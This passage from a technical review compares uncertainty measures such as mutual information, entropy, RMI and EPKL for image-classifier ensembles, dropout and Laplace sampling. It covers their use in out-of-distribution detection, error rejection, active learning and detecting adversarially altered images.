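Schweighofer and colleagues call deep ensembles a global sampling method because the members usually end training at separate solutions. They call dropout and the Laplace approximation local because these methods sample variations of one trained network. Local samples show how much a prediction varies around one solution. That variation can be small even on an image that a separately trained network would classify quite differently.

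The Laplace approximation in these experiments varies only the last layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into raw scores, so every sample uses the same features. The predictions of ensemble members plausibly differ on mildly damaged images because the members rely on different details, and the predictions of last-layer samples cannot differ for that reason.

### Dropout and Laplace in the same tests

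Schweighofer and colleagues repeated their tests with ten samples from each method and compared the quality of the samples. The average of an ensemble was more accurate than its individual members on all four training datasets. Individual dropout and Laplace samples were less accurate than the original network. Averaging the dropout samples brought accuracy back to about the original level, but the Laplace average stayed below it.

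On CIFAR10 and SVHN, the three methods gave similar amounts of uncertainty. On CIFAR100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the ensembles had almost no uncertainty on many more test images. The Laplace samples disagreed more on the test images, so their disagreement is a weaker sign that an image is unfamiliar.

Dropout ranked the measures roughly as the ensembles did in the OOD tests. The entropy of the average and the expected pairwise cross-entropy again had the highest average AUROCs over the 16 pairs of datasets. But epistemic measures did best when dropout networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet were used to detect CIFAR10 or CIFAR100 images.

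Under Laplace, all the measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty performed almost identically, and all did much better than every epistemic measure. The same was true on CIFAR10-C at every severity level. With dropout, the best measures of each kind performed about equally well on CIFAR10-C at every severity level except the highest.

The rank correlations help explain the Laplace result. With Laplace, all the total and aleatoric measures ranked LSUN images in nearly the same order for networks trained on CIFAR10. With dropout and ensembles, the correlations on LSUN were very low overall. On the CIFAR10 test images, the correlations were similar for Laplace and ensembles and even higher for dropout, including between epistemic and aleatoric measures.

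Schweighofer and colleagues think that Laplace samples probably do not disagree strongly with the original network on OOD images. The arithmetic supports this, because measures of total uncertainty add a divergence to an entropy. If the divergence hardly varies between images, the entropy alone determines their order. Total uncertainty and entropy would also order the images the same way if disagreement were large and rose in step with entropy, but then the epistemic measures would have detected OOD images as well as entropy did.

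Last-layer samples can disagree less about a strange image than about a clear one. For example, suppose the raw score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by a weight times the strength of one feature, and the weight is 1.5 in one Laplace sample and 2.5 in another.

| Photograph | Feature strength | Probabilities of "cat" | Entropy of the average | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 2 | 95.3% and 99.3% | 0.124 | 0.009 |
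| Unfamiliar object | 0.2 | 57.4% and 62.2% | 0.674 | 0.001 |

The weak feature makes both samples' predictions uncertain and shrinks the effect of the difference between their weights. Entropy ranks the unfamiliar object first and MI ranks it last. The opposite can happen with an image that strongly activates a feature rarely seen in training, because the Laplace Gaussian is wide in directions the data barely constrain. Which effect dominates depends on the images.

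### Epistemic measures compared with one another

Hofman and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that MI performs best for OOD detection. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR10 and used CIFAR100, SVHN and the scene dataset Places365 as OOD data. For each sampling method, they compared MI with the Brier and zero-one versions of Bregman information. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over three runs.

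| OOD images | Sampling method | MI | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | Dropout | 82.9 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR100 | Ensemble | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR100 | Laplace | 84.5 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 83.7 | 82.8 | 71.4 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 86.3 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |
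| SVHN | Laplace | 86.5 | 85.6 | 82.6 |

MI comes first in every row, but the table compares only three epistemic measures and leaves out entropy, RMI and EPKL. It therefore does not contradict the finding that entropy usually beats the divergences. Entropy could have had a small lead here too, as it did with CIFAR10 ensembles on SVHN in Kotelevskii and Panov's tests. The table supports building an epistemic measure of this type from log loss, although the advantage over the Brier version is at most 1.3 points.

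Both groups used the same software to apply Laplace to the last layer, yet here MI under Laplace does about as well as MI from an ensemble, and slightly better on Places365. Last-layer samples evidently disagree more about many unfamiliar images. The weak-feature effect can therefore explain only part of why entropy beat MI under Laplace in the other experiments.

#### Why the zero-one gap depends on the method

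The zero-one version trails MI by about 13 points with dropout, 10 with ensembles and only 4 with Laplace. It gives a score of zero to every image on which all samples choose the same class, and these ties limit the AUROC. If the samples agree for 90% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones, the maximum AUROC is 78%, reached when all the remaining unfamiliar images outrank every familiar one. If those shares are 80% and 25%, the maximum is 85%.

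The gap is small probably because the Laplace samples changed the top class on more images, leaving fewer ties. Counting the zero scores under each method would test this. The number of samples alone cannot explain the gap, because Hofman and colleagues drew 20 from both dropout and Laplace, and dropout had the largest gap. Their ensembles had only five members, so differences between the ensemble rows and the others may come partly from sample size.

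#### Problems with more classes

Hofman and colleagues ran further tests with dropout and Laplace on two networks that others had trained. One classifies images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the other into the 101 dishes of Food101. MI again came first in all 14 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. With dropout, ImageNet as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data, MI had an AUROC of 96.9%, the zero-one version 85.7% and the Brier version 58.0%. The repeated runs used the same trained network with different random subsets of images, so the small standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary between networks.

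The Brier version was second in every comparison on CIFAR10 but last in ten of these 14, probably because of the number of classes. Suppose two models give every class the same probability on average, but one gives half the classes 50% more than the average and the rest 50% less, while the other does the reverse. MI is 0.131 whatever the number of classes. The Brier version is 0.025 with ten classes but 0.00025 with 1,000, because it adds up squared differences between probabilities, which are tiny when spread over so many classes. An unfamiliar image that makes the samples spread their probability over hundreds of classes can therefore score lower on the Brier version than a familiar image on which the samples differ slightly about two classes.

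### The number of samples

Neither group varied the number of samples in its OOD tests, but we can calculate some of the effects. If half the plausible models give "cat" 1% and the other half give it 99%, the usual estimates from five samples are too low on average by 17% for MI, 20% for EPKL and 21% for RMI. The percentages for MI and RMI vary between inputs, unlike the one for EPKL, so the number of samples can also change how MI and RMI rank inputs.

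The effect on MI can be large when there are many classes. Suppose that, on each of two images, each model gives almost all the probability to one class. On the first image, 70% of the plausible models predict the same class, and each of the rest predicts one of 1,000 others at random. On the second, the models are split equally among five classes.

| Samples | MI on the first image | MI on the second image |
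|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| 20 | about 1.1 | about 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.68 | 1.61 |

Both five and twenty samples give the wrong order on average, though few real images will be this extreme. Schweighofer and colleagues used ten samples for every method. This makes the comparison fair, but the example shows that it doesn't guarantee scores close to their limits.

### Larger models disagree less

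Disagreement also depends on model size. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) calls the decline in disagreement as models grow "epistemic uncertainty collapse". The paper first considers a case where this must happen, in which many networks are divided into groups and each group's average prediction is used as one sample. As the groups grow, their averages all approach the average of all plausible models, so the MI between groups approaches zero.

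The disagreement has not gone away, because

MI of all networks = MI between groups + mean MI within groups

If two networks give "cat" 90% and two give it 10%, pairing each 90% network with a 10% network produces two groups that both average 50%. The MI between the groups is then zero, and the total MI of 0.368 is all within them.

RMI and EPKL also shrink, and the three measures become more alike. In the table, half the plausible models again give "cat" a 1% probability and half give it 99%. The values are exact for an unlimited number of randomly formed groups.

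| Networks per group | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 1.614 | 2.252 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.807 | 1.126 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.270 | 0.413 |
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.145 |

RMI is 2.5 times as large as MI for single networks but only 1.25 times as large for groups of eight. The difference between RMI and MI comes from near-zero probabilities, and a group's average probability for a class is close to zero only if every member's is.

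Kirsch tested how grouping networks affects OOD detection, using 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR10 and SVHN as the OOD data. The groupings ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, MI fell and its AUROC slowly declined. Kirsch describes the decline in AUROC as modest but large enough to separate a state-of-the-art detector from a basic one.

This experiment makes the groups larger and reduces their number at the same time. When the networks nearly agree, the expected MI estimate for two groups of twelve is 1/23 of the estimate for 24 single networks. Averaging within the groups accounts for a factor of 12, and having only two samples accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. Reducing every estimate by the same factor would not affect the AUROC, but estimates from two samples are also noisier, and this noise does affect it. In a small regression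 example, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and still found that disagreement shrank as the groups grew, so the fall in disagreement does not depend on having fewer groups.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already works like an ensemble because its layers average over many units, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. To look for this effect, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks, each with two hidden layers, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. As the networks became wider, MI fell on both the digits and unfamiliar images of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The difference in average MI between clothing and digits also shrank, but the AUROC rose slightly for both MI and the entropy of the average. Detection can therefore improve while disagreement shrinks, provided that disagreement shrinks enough on familiar images.

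Fellaji and Pennerath (*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, 2024) had already found too little epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks across several experiments, and warned that this harms OOD detection. According to Kirsch, their OOD results became significantly worse for simple networks trained on CIFAR10 but not on MNIST. The effect of size on detection evidently depends on the task, and neither paper shows how RMI or EPKL would have performed.

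Kirsch also connects the collapse to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes infinitely wide networks, and writes that all members of an ensemble of such networks converge to the same function. This holds only if the networks have the same outputs before training. If their random initial outputs differ, some of that difference remains on inputs away from the training data, even at infinite width.

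Kirsch tested whether the lost disagreement is hidden inside a wide network by searching one trained MNIST network for ten subsets of its weights that each fitted the training data but differed as much as possible from one another. These ten sub-networks recovered most of the MI of an ensemble of separately trained networks of the same width. But the search favoured differences between the subsets, so finding ten different ones does not prove that the full network was averaging over them. The entropy of the sub-networks' average prediction was also worse at detecting clothing images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

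## Results on other tasks: rejecting errors, choosing data to label, detecting attacked inputs

People also use uncertainty measures on familiar inputs to find the answers most likely to be wrong or the images most worth labelling. In most tests of these uses, MI does better than EPKL and RMI, but measures of total uncertainty often do better than MI.

### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only the inputs it is most certain about and leaves the rest to a person or a slower method. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it answers against the share it answers. The area under this curve (AUARC) is the average of those accuracies, and it is high when the uncertainty measure gives the classifier's mistakes the highest scores.

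Suppose a classifier labels four photographs and gets one wrong. If it is most uncertain about the mislabeled one, its accuracy is 100% on the two most certain photographs, 100% on the three most certain and 75% on all four, an average of 91.7%. If the mislabeled one is the second most certain, the accuracies are 50%, 67% and 75%, an average of 63.9%. Rejecting photographs at random gives 75% on average at every step.

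Hofman and colleagues prove which order is best, for any loss. Put n inputs in order, most certain first, and write c_j for the expected loss on the input in place j. The average loss on the first k inputs is

(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_k) / k

Now add up these averages for every k from 1 to n. The loss c_j appears in every average with k of at least j, so the total is

Σ c_j × [1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n]

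For four inputs, the weights in brackets are 2.083, 1.083, 0.583 and 0.250. Because they decrease from first place to last, swapping two neighbours lowers the total whenever the first has the larger expected loss. Ranking inputs from smallest to largest expected loss therefore gives the lowest total. This also holds for a curve that starts at the most certain 50%, because the weights still never increase from one place to the next.

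Nobody knows the true expected loss, but the sampled models give an estimate. If the average predicts and each sample may be the true model, the estimate is

mean over w of L(p_w, p̄) = H(p̄)

which is the total uncertainty under the loss that judges the classifier. For log loss this is the entropy of the average. Accuracy corresponds to the zero-one loss, for which the total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest p̄(y).

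With more than two classes, the two measures can disagree. Suppose the average prediction for one image is split evenly between two classes, while for another it gives one class 60% and four others 10% each. The second image has the higher entropy (1.227 against 0.693), so rejecting by entropy removes it first. But its expected error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for the first image, so rejecting the first image improves accuracy more.

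The result depends on the quality of the posterior samples, and Hofman and colleagues warn that a poor approximation of the posterior makes the ranking less clear. The estimates must put the inputs in the same order as the true expected losses, but their values need not be accurate.

MI does not reflect the risk of errors caused by noise, so a classifier that rejects the inputs with the highest MI would reject the very dark photograph last. Hofman and colleagues therefore question the practice, found in many papers, of judging epistemic measures by rejection curves.

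They tested the argument with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and treated each tree as a sampled model. The task in one dataset is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land, and in the other it is to predict the value of a poker hand. The table gives the error rate averaged over the whole rejection curve and three runs, so lower is better.

| Measure used for rejection | Forest types | Poker hands |
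|---|---|---|
| Zero-one total uncertainty | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Zero-one Bregman information | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Expected entropy | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| MI | 0.276 | 0.224 |

On forest types, the matching measure leads by much more than the variation between runs. On poker hands, it leads entropy by about one standard deviation. Hofman and colleagues also judged the forests by log loss and the Brier score. In all six comparisons of total uncertainty, the matching measure was first or within 0.002 of first. Choosing between total and epistemic uncertainty mattered much more than matching the losses, except when they judged by error rate.

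### Matching the measure to the model that predicts

With a small change, the argument also applies to a single fixed network. The network's expected error rate is 1 minus the probability that p̄ gives to the network's own top class. Suppose again that nine of ten models give "cat" 90% and the tenth gives it 10%, so p̄ gives "cat" 82%. The expected error rate is 18% if one of the nine makes the prediction and 82% if the tenth does. The entropy of p̄ is 0.471 in both cases, so a user of the tenth model cannot tell from it that this answer should be distrusted.

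Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty measure should match the model that makes the predictions. They used the ResNet-18 ensembles from their OOD tests and evaluated them on the test images of the four training datasets. The table shows AUARCs in percent, averaged over the four datasets and five runs, for curves that start at the most certain 50% of images. The two fixed-network measures compare one ensemble member with each sample in turn.

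| Measure | The average predicts | One fixed network predicts | A fresh sample predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pairwise cross-entropy | 90.30 | 88.22 | 88.90 |
| Entropy of the average | 90.23 | 88.12 | 88.79 |
| Expected entropy | 90.11 | 87.95 | 88.63 |
| MI | 90.07 | 88.12 | 88.75 |
| EPKL | 89.78 | 87.85 | 88.48 |
| RMI | 89.52 | 87.60 | 88.22 |
| Fixed-network cross-entropy | 89.46 | 88.24 | 87.96 |
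| Fixed-network divergence | 89.17 | 88.23 | 87.73 |
| Random rejection | 83.02 | 79.67 | 80.53 |

Expected pairwise cross-entropy works best when the predictions come from the model average or a newly sampled network, while a fixed-network measure works best when they come from a fixed network. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that users should choose a measure that matches the model making the predictions.

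One kind of mismatch lowers performance much more than the other, however. Using a fixed-network measure when the average predicts loses at least 0.8 points, many times the standard deviation between runs. Using expected pairwise cross-entropy when a fixed network predicts loses 0.02 points, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.1. Someone who does not know which model will predict can therefore use expected pairwise cross-entropy with almost no loss, provided that the samples come from an ensemble.

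MI beats EPKL and EPKL beats RMI in all three columns, but the gaps are small compared with each measure's gain over random rejection. When the average prediction is used, RMI improves on random rejection by 6.5 points, and MI improves on RMI by only 0.55 points.

These scores are based on accuracy, and in theory the zero-one total uncertainty is the best measure for that. The comparison covers only measures built from log loss, so a score as simple as the largest class probability of the averaged prediction might have done better than all of them.

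#### Dropout and Laplace samples

Schweighofer and colleagues found that, with dropout and the Laplace approximation, fixed-network measures do best whichever model makes the predictions. The fixed network here is the original trained one. The AUARCs in the table are for predictions made by the average.

| Measure | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy from the original network to each sample | 87.44 | 87.35 |
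| Cross-entropy from the original network to the average | 87.34 | 87.42 |
| Entropy of the original network | 87.35 | 87.24 |
| Expected pairwise cross-entropy | 87.00 | 86.81 |
| Entropy of the average | 86.96 | 86.97 |
| MI | 86.37 | 85.77 |
| EPKL | 85.76 | 85.13 |
| RMI | 85.28 | 84.68 |
| Random rejection | 79.36 | 79.30 |

Schweighofer and colleagues say this is because the samples are local variations of the original network, so that network's own uncertainty is highly informative. An ensemble has no central network that its members vary around.

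The entropy of the original network needs no sampling, yet it beats every measure built only from the samples. Drawing ten samples and using the best measure improves on it by 0.09 points with Laplace and 0.18 with dropout. For a fixed member of an ensemble, its own entropy gives an AUARC of 87.50, and comparing it with the other members adds 0.74 points. Training separate networks therefore helps much more than local sampling when rejecting errors on familiar images.

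MI again outperforms EPKL, which outperforms RMI, in all nine combinations of sampling method and predicting model. This is probably because RMI is sensitive to near-zero probabilities, which can make a prediction look doubtful even if most of the models are right.

### Telling wrong answers from right ones

AUARC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how its uncertainty scores rank the inputs. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has an AUARC of at least 98.6% on such a curve, even with the worst possible ranking. Error detection removes most of this dependence by treating wrong answers as the positive cases and computing an AUROC.

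Schweighofer and colleagues find the same pattern as before. With ensembles, the fixed-network divergence is best for detecting a fixed network's errors, while expected pairwise cross-entropy is best when the prediction comes from the average of the networks or from a newly sampled network. With dropout and Laplace, a fixed-network cross-entropy is always best. Changing the network architecture made no major difference.

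Kotelevskii and Panov used their versions of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with swapped labels to test how noise affects error detection. In another version of CIFAR10, they withheld one class from two of an ensemble's 20 networks, a second from two others and a third from another two. The table gives AUROCs in percent, pooled over several scoring rules as in their OOD tests.

| Training data | Expected entropy | Entropy of the average | Expected pairwise loss | Bregman information | Reverse Bregman information | Pairwise divergence |
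|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.30 | 94.76 | 94.79 | 94.68 | 94.60 | 94.65 |
| CIFAR100 | 86.12 | 86.81 | 86.86 | 83.74 | 81.92 | 83.04 |
| CIFAR10 with swapped labels | 80.57 | 81.42 | 80.53 | 74.77 | 73.98 | 74.31 |
| CIFAR100 with swapped labels | 82.66 | 82.62 | 82.28 | 73.28 | 71.25 | 72.37 |
| CIFAR10 with withheld classes | 94.47 | 92.99 | 89.30 | 86.34 | 80.86 | 82.49 |

On ordinary CIFAR10, all six measures are within half a point of one another, but they differ more when some labels are swapped. The entropy of the average then increases its lead over Bregman information from 0.1 to 6.7 points on CIFAR10 and from 3.1 to 9.3 points on CIFAR100. Networks that learn from noisy labels can agree that an image might belong to either of two classes. They will often be wrong about such an image, but a divergence won't detect this because the networks don't disagree.

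As Kotelevskii and Panov conclude, none of the three divergence measures ranks first in all their tests, but Bregman information, the general form of MI, comes close. It ranks first in every row of the table, where the scoring rule matches the training loss. When they do not match, it still ranks first on four of the five datasets, and the pairwise divergence ranks first on the fifth, ordinary CIFAR10. The order on CIFAR10 means little, because the three measures' matched scores there differ by less than 0.1 points.

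#### Disagreement about correct answers

Disagreement between networks can mislead when some of them were trained without certain classes. For example, 18 networks might give "cat" a probability of 99% on one photograph, while two networks that never saw a cat give it one in a million. On a second photograph, half the networks might give "cat" 70% and half 30%.

| Measure | First photograph | Second photograph |
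|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "cat" | 89% | 50% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.344 | 0.693 |
| MI | 0.294 | 0.082 |
| RMI | 1.346 | 0.087 |

The ensemble's answer is probably right on the first photograph and has at most an even chance of being right on the second. Entropy is higher for the second, while MI and RMI are higher for the first, RMI by a much larger factor. This fits the last row of the results, where RMI does worst and expected entropy, which ignores disagreement between ensemble members, does best. Adding expected pairwise KL to expected entropy lowers its AUROC by five points.

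Few people would deliberately train an ensemble this way, but hospitals or companies that pool separately trained models could easily end up with members that lack different classes. The members really do disagree, which would matter to someone picking one of the 20 networks at random, but their disagreement is a poor guide to whether the average is wrong.

### Choosing which data to label

In active learning, a learner starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. In each round it scores the pool, gets labels for the highest-scoring inputs, and trains again. A good measure lets the learner reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. Houlsby and colleagues proposed MI for this task.

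Schweighofer and colleagues compared measures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, MI was the best epistemic measure, and RMI and EPKL were the worst of all the measures tested. But the entropy of the average prediction and the expected pairwise cross-entropy did as well as MI, and expected entropy did very well.

On Fashion-MNIST, the entropy of the average and the expected entropy both beat all three divergence measures. Random selection was about as good as the divergence measures up to roughly 1,500 labels and slightly better after that. Results varied more between runs than on MNIST, so random selection's small lead is uncertain, but there is no sign that measuring disagreement saved any labels.

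Hofman and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they compared MI with the Brier and zero-one versions of Bregman information on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and four sets of medical images. They report that the zero-one version consistently did best. They attribute this to labels being most useful where plausible models choose different classes. MI also rises when the models agree on the class and differ only in confidence, and labels for such images may do little to reduce the error rate.

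The two sets of experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| Setting | MNIST, ensemble tests | Fashion-MNIST, ensemble tests | MNIST, dropout tests | Fashion-MNIST, dropout tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per image | 5 networks | 5 networks | 20 dropout samples | 20 dropout samples |
| Labels at the start | 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Labels added per round | 5 | 15 | 100 | 500 |
| Runs | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

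Schweighofer and colleagues ran the ensemble tests, and Hofman and colleagues ran the dropout tests. MI is the only measure in both, so the findings do not strictly conflict. On MNIST, MI can do better than RMI and EPKL but worse than the zero-one version. On Fashion-MNIST, entropy did better than MI in one set of tests and the zero-one version did better than MI in the other, but nobody compared entropy with the zero-one version.

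#### Starting sets and batch sizes

The number of labels at the start probably affects the results. In the ensemble tests on MNIST, random selection beat every measure until the learner had about 100 labels. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that networks trained on so few images are too poorly determined for their uncertainty to be a useful guide. The dropout tests on MNIST skipped this stage because they began at 100 labels. They ran for 50 rounds, to about 5,000 labels, where the remaining errors may be quite different.

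Very small training sets may also explain why RMI and EPKL did badly. Five networks that have each fitted the same 20 digits can easily be extremely confident and wrong about the rest of the pool, and their near-zero probabilities then dominate RMI and EPKL. If this explanation is right, repeating the experiment with more networks or with a floor on the probabilities should bring RMI and EPKL closer to MI.

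Batch size matters because these measures score each image separately. The first label for an unusual way of writing a 7 may be very informative, but 99 more labels for nearly identical 7s add little. Young's example of a hidden bit is the extreme case, where a batch of 500 inputs of the second type would waste 499 labels. The dropout tests on Fashion-MNIST added 500 images per round and the ensemble tests only 15, so redundancy may have hurt MI's results more in the dropout tests. Varying the batch size while keeping the total number of labels fixed would measure this effect.

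#### Why expected entropy did well

Choosing data by expected entropy can waste labels on inputs whose outcome is random, but the method's good results suggest that this was a minor problem here. If a dataset has few ambiguous images, the images with high expected entropy are mostly near a boundary that the networks have not yet learned, so labeling them is useful.

But low noise cannot be the whole explanation. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the classes of Fashion-MNIST as less clear-cut than those of MNIST, so expected entropy should have done worse relative to MI on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, but it did better. The larger starting set, the noisier MI estimates from only five networks and the greater difficulty of the task could each have contributed, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

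### Detecting attacked images

An adversarial image is one altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Schweighofer and colleagues took test images that a single network classified correctly, altered them using two standard attacks on that network, FGSM and PGD, and kept those that fooled it. They measured how well each uncertainty measure separated the altered images from the originals. Their aim was to study how the measures behave, and they do not present any of them as a defence.

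Total and aleatoric measures that use the whole ensemble were best at detecting FGSM attacks, much as in the OOD tests, but epistemic measures were best at detecting PGD attacks.

The difference comes partly from the attacked network's confidence. FGSM made that network less certain, so entropy rose. PGD made it more certain than it was on the originals, and its entropy was then worse than random at detecting the altered images. For example, five networks might all give "cat" 90% on an original photograph. After an attack on the first network, it might give "cat" 0.1% while the other four give it 70%.

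| Measure | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the attacked network | 0.325 | 0.008 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.325 | 0.686 |
| MI | 0 | 0.196 |

The attacked network looks more certain than before, so one can see the problem only by comparing it with the other networks. An alternative is to flag images with unusually low entropy, and in the PGD test the attacked network's own entropy performed best of all the measures. However, this rule requires knowing which attack to expect, and it would fail against FGSM.

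Disagreement between the networks helps detect attacked inputs in this test because the attack targeted one network and left the others at least partly unaffected. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results for an attack on the networks' average prediction, since altered images often fool other networks of the same design, but they did not test such an attack.

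## What success at out-of-distribution detection shows about epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often treat OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty. They reason that a model lacks knowledge about unfamiliar inputs, so its epistemic uncertainty should be high there, and the best measure of it should be the one that best detects those inputs. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) follow this reasoning in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They compared 18 methods on ImageNet photographs, with mildly damaged copies as the OOD images, and took a higher AUROC to mean that a method captures epistemic uncertainty better.

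Success at detecting out-of-distribution inputs shows that a method measures epistemic uncertainty well only if unfamiliar inputs have higher epistemic uncertainty than familiar ones and a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would be the best possible detector. Neither condition holds in general.

In the tests by Schweighofer and colleagues, expected entropy had the highest average AUROC for two of the three network architectures. If success at OOD detection showed how well a measure captures epistemic uncertainty, expected entropy would be the best measure for those two architectures, even though it is zero when two models are certain of opposite classes. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly report that aleatoric estimates detect OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones.

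### Are models always uncertain about unfamiliar inputs?

Unfamiliar inputs have high epistemic uncertainty by definition if the term means distance from the training data, but they may have very little if it means disagreement between plausible models.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog has the features the classifier uses to tell trucks from cars. Every plausible model could make the same mistake, because telling cars from trucks doesn't require features that distinguish dogs from vehicles.

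Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from OOD ones using a network's features, to see how often the necessary features are missing. This classifier had a large advantage over normal detectors, which have no labelled OOD examples to learn from. Its AUROC on a difficult OOD set was still more than five points short of perfect, even with the largest network they tried. They treat this as a limit on any detector that uses those features, though a non-linear classifier might do somewhat better. The same problem applies to last-layer Laplace samples, because they all share one set of features.

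A model can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right. Scores based on a single network's predictions separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. This is more of a problem for entropy than for MI, which stays low when models agree that two labels are equally likely.

With unlimited in-distribution training data, the posterior collapses to one setting of the weights, and MI is zero for every input, including OOD inputs. Li and colleagues conclude from this that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection.

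However, the collapse is not inevitable. In Young's example of the hidden bit, no amount of data of the first type lowers MI for the second type. Similarly, a large network may have many weight settings that agree on all cats and dogs but disagree on pigeons. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so if more data lowers MI from 0.1 to 0.001 for a pigeon and from 0.02 to 0.0002 for a cat, the pigeon still ranks above the cat.

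Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with a Laplace approximation on fixed features, where detection got worse as the training set grew. They plot the largest class probability of the average prediction, not MI, so the experiment does not show that MI became a worse detector. They are still right that epistemic uncertainty and being OOD are different properties, because more training data can change the epistemic uncertainty on an input without changing whether the input is OOD.

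### Inputs with no true answer

MI is supposed to estimate how far a model's predicted probabilities diverge from the true ones. As Kotelevskii and Panov acknowledge, a pigeon has no true probabilities of "cat" and "dog", so this divergence is undefined.

They use this to explain why the divergence measures did badly on images of unfamiliar things, where they consider their approximation of the truth poor. But if there is no truth to approximate, the approximation is neither good nor bad. The AUROC on house numbers, whether high or low, is therefore no evidence of how well MI estimates this divergence. For blurred photographs of cats and dogs, the divergence does exist, so detection results could in principle provide some evidence about it.

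One might try to repair the definition by adding a third class, "neither", and giving it a true probability of 100% for the pigeon. The classifier gives this class no probability, so the KL divergence is infinite whatever the models predict. Under the Brier score, the divergence is finite:

1 + q(cat)² + q(dog)²

The error is 1.5 if the prediction q is an even split and 1.905 if q gives one animal 95%. If five models all put 95% on "cat", their average prediction is therefore further from the truth than that of five models that disagree and average 50%. But MI is higher for the models that disagree.

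### The best possible detector

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, ask which score would be best at OOD detection if everything were known. The answer is the density ratio,

score(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

which compares how common an input is in the OOD data with how common it is in the familiar data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from 1933, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The density ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC.

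This ratio depends on the OOD data used in the test. In the invented example below, a cat-and-dog classifier must detect photographs from either an unfocused camera or a night camera.

| Kind of photograph | Share of familiar photographs | Share from unfocused camera | Share from night camera | Ratio, unfocused | Ratio, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Clear | 80% | 45% | 45% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
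| Dark | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.5 | 5 |

The best order for one camera is the reverse of the best order for the other. The epistemic uncertainty about a photograph depends on the classifier and its training data, not on the other photographs in the test, so even a perfect measure of it could not give the best order for both cameras.

Knowing exactly how common each input is in the familiar data would not be enough either. Li and colleagues consider normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 1, where familiar inputs have mean 0 and OOD inputs have mean 2. Flagging the inputs that are rarest under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of only 85.5%, because it also flags familiar inputs far below 0. The density ratio ranks larger values higher and reaches 92.1%.

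### When detection is the goal

None of this matters to someone who only wants to detect unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, criticise OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty but consider it appropriate when the goal is detection. A hospital that wants a doctor to check scans from unfamiliar machines can choose the score with the highest AUROC, whatever that score measures. The test data should resemble the scans the hospital expects, because the best score for one kind of data may not be the best for another. In the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the best detector had been trained on images with the same level of damage as the test images, and its lead disappeared at the next level of damage.

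Li and colleagues add that detection is sometimes the wrong goal. For a scan from a new machine or a slightly noisy photograph, a correct answer is usually more useful than a warning that the input is unfamiliar. When they trained a CIFAR10 network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, it detected most kinds of unfamiliar images better, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

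### Images with many human labels

Measuring epistemic uncertainty itself requires something closer to the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues use images that many people have labelled. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. If 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% a dog, these shares stand in for the true probabilities.

A prediction's regret is its extra loss compared with predicting these probabilities. Under log loss, MI estimates the regret of the models' averaged prediction. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and Laplace, by measuring how much regret remained after rejecting the images with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty.

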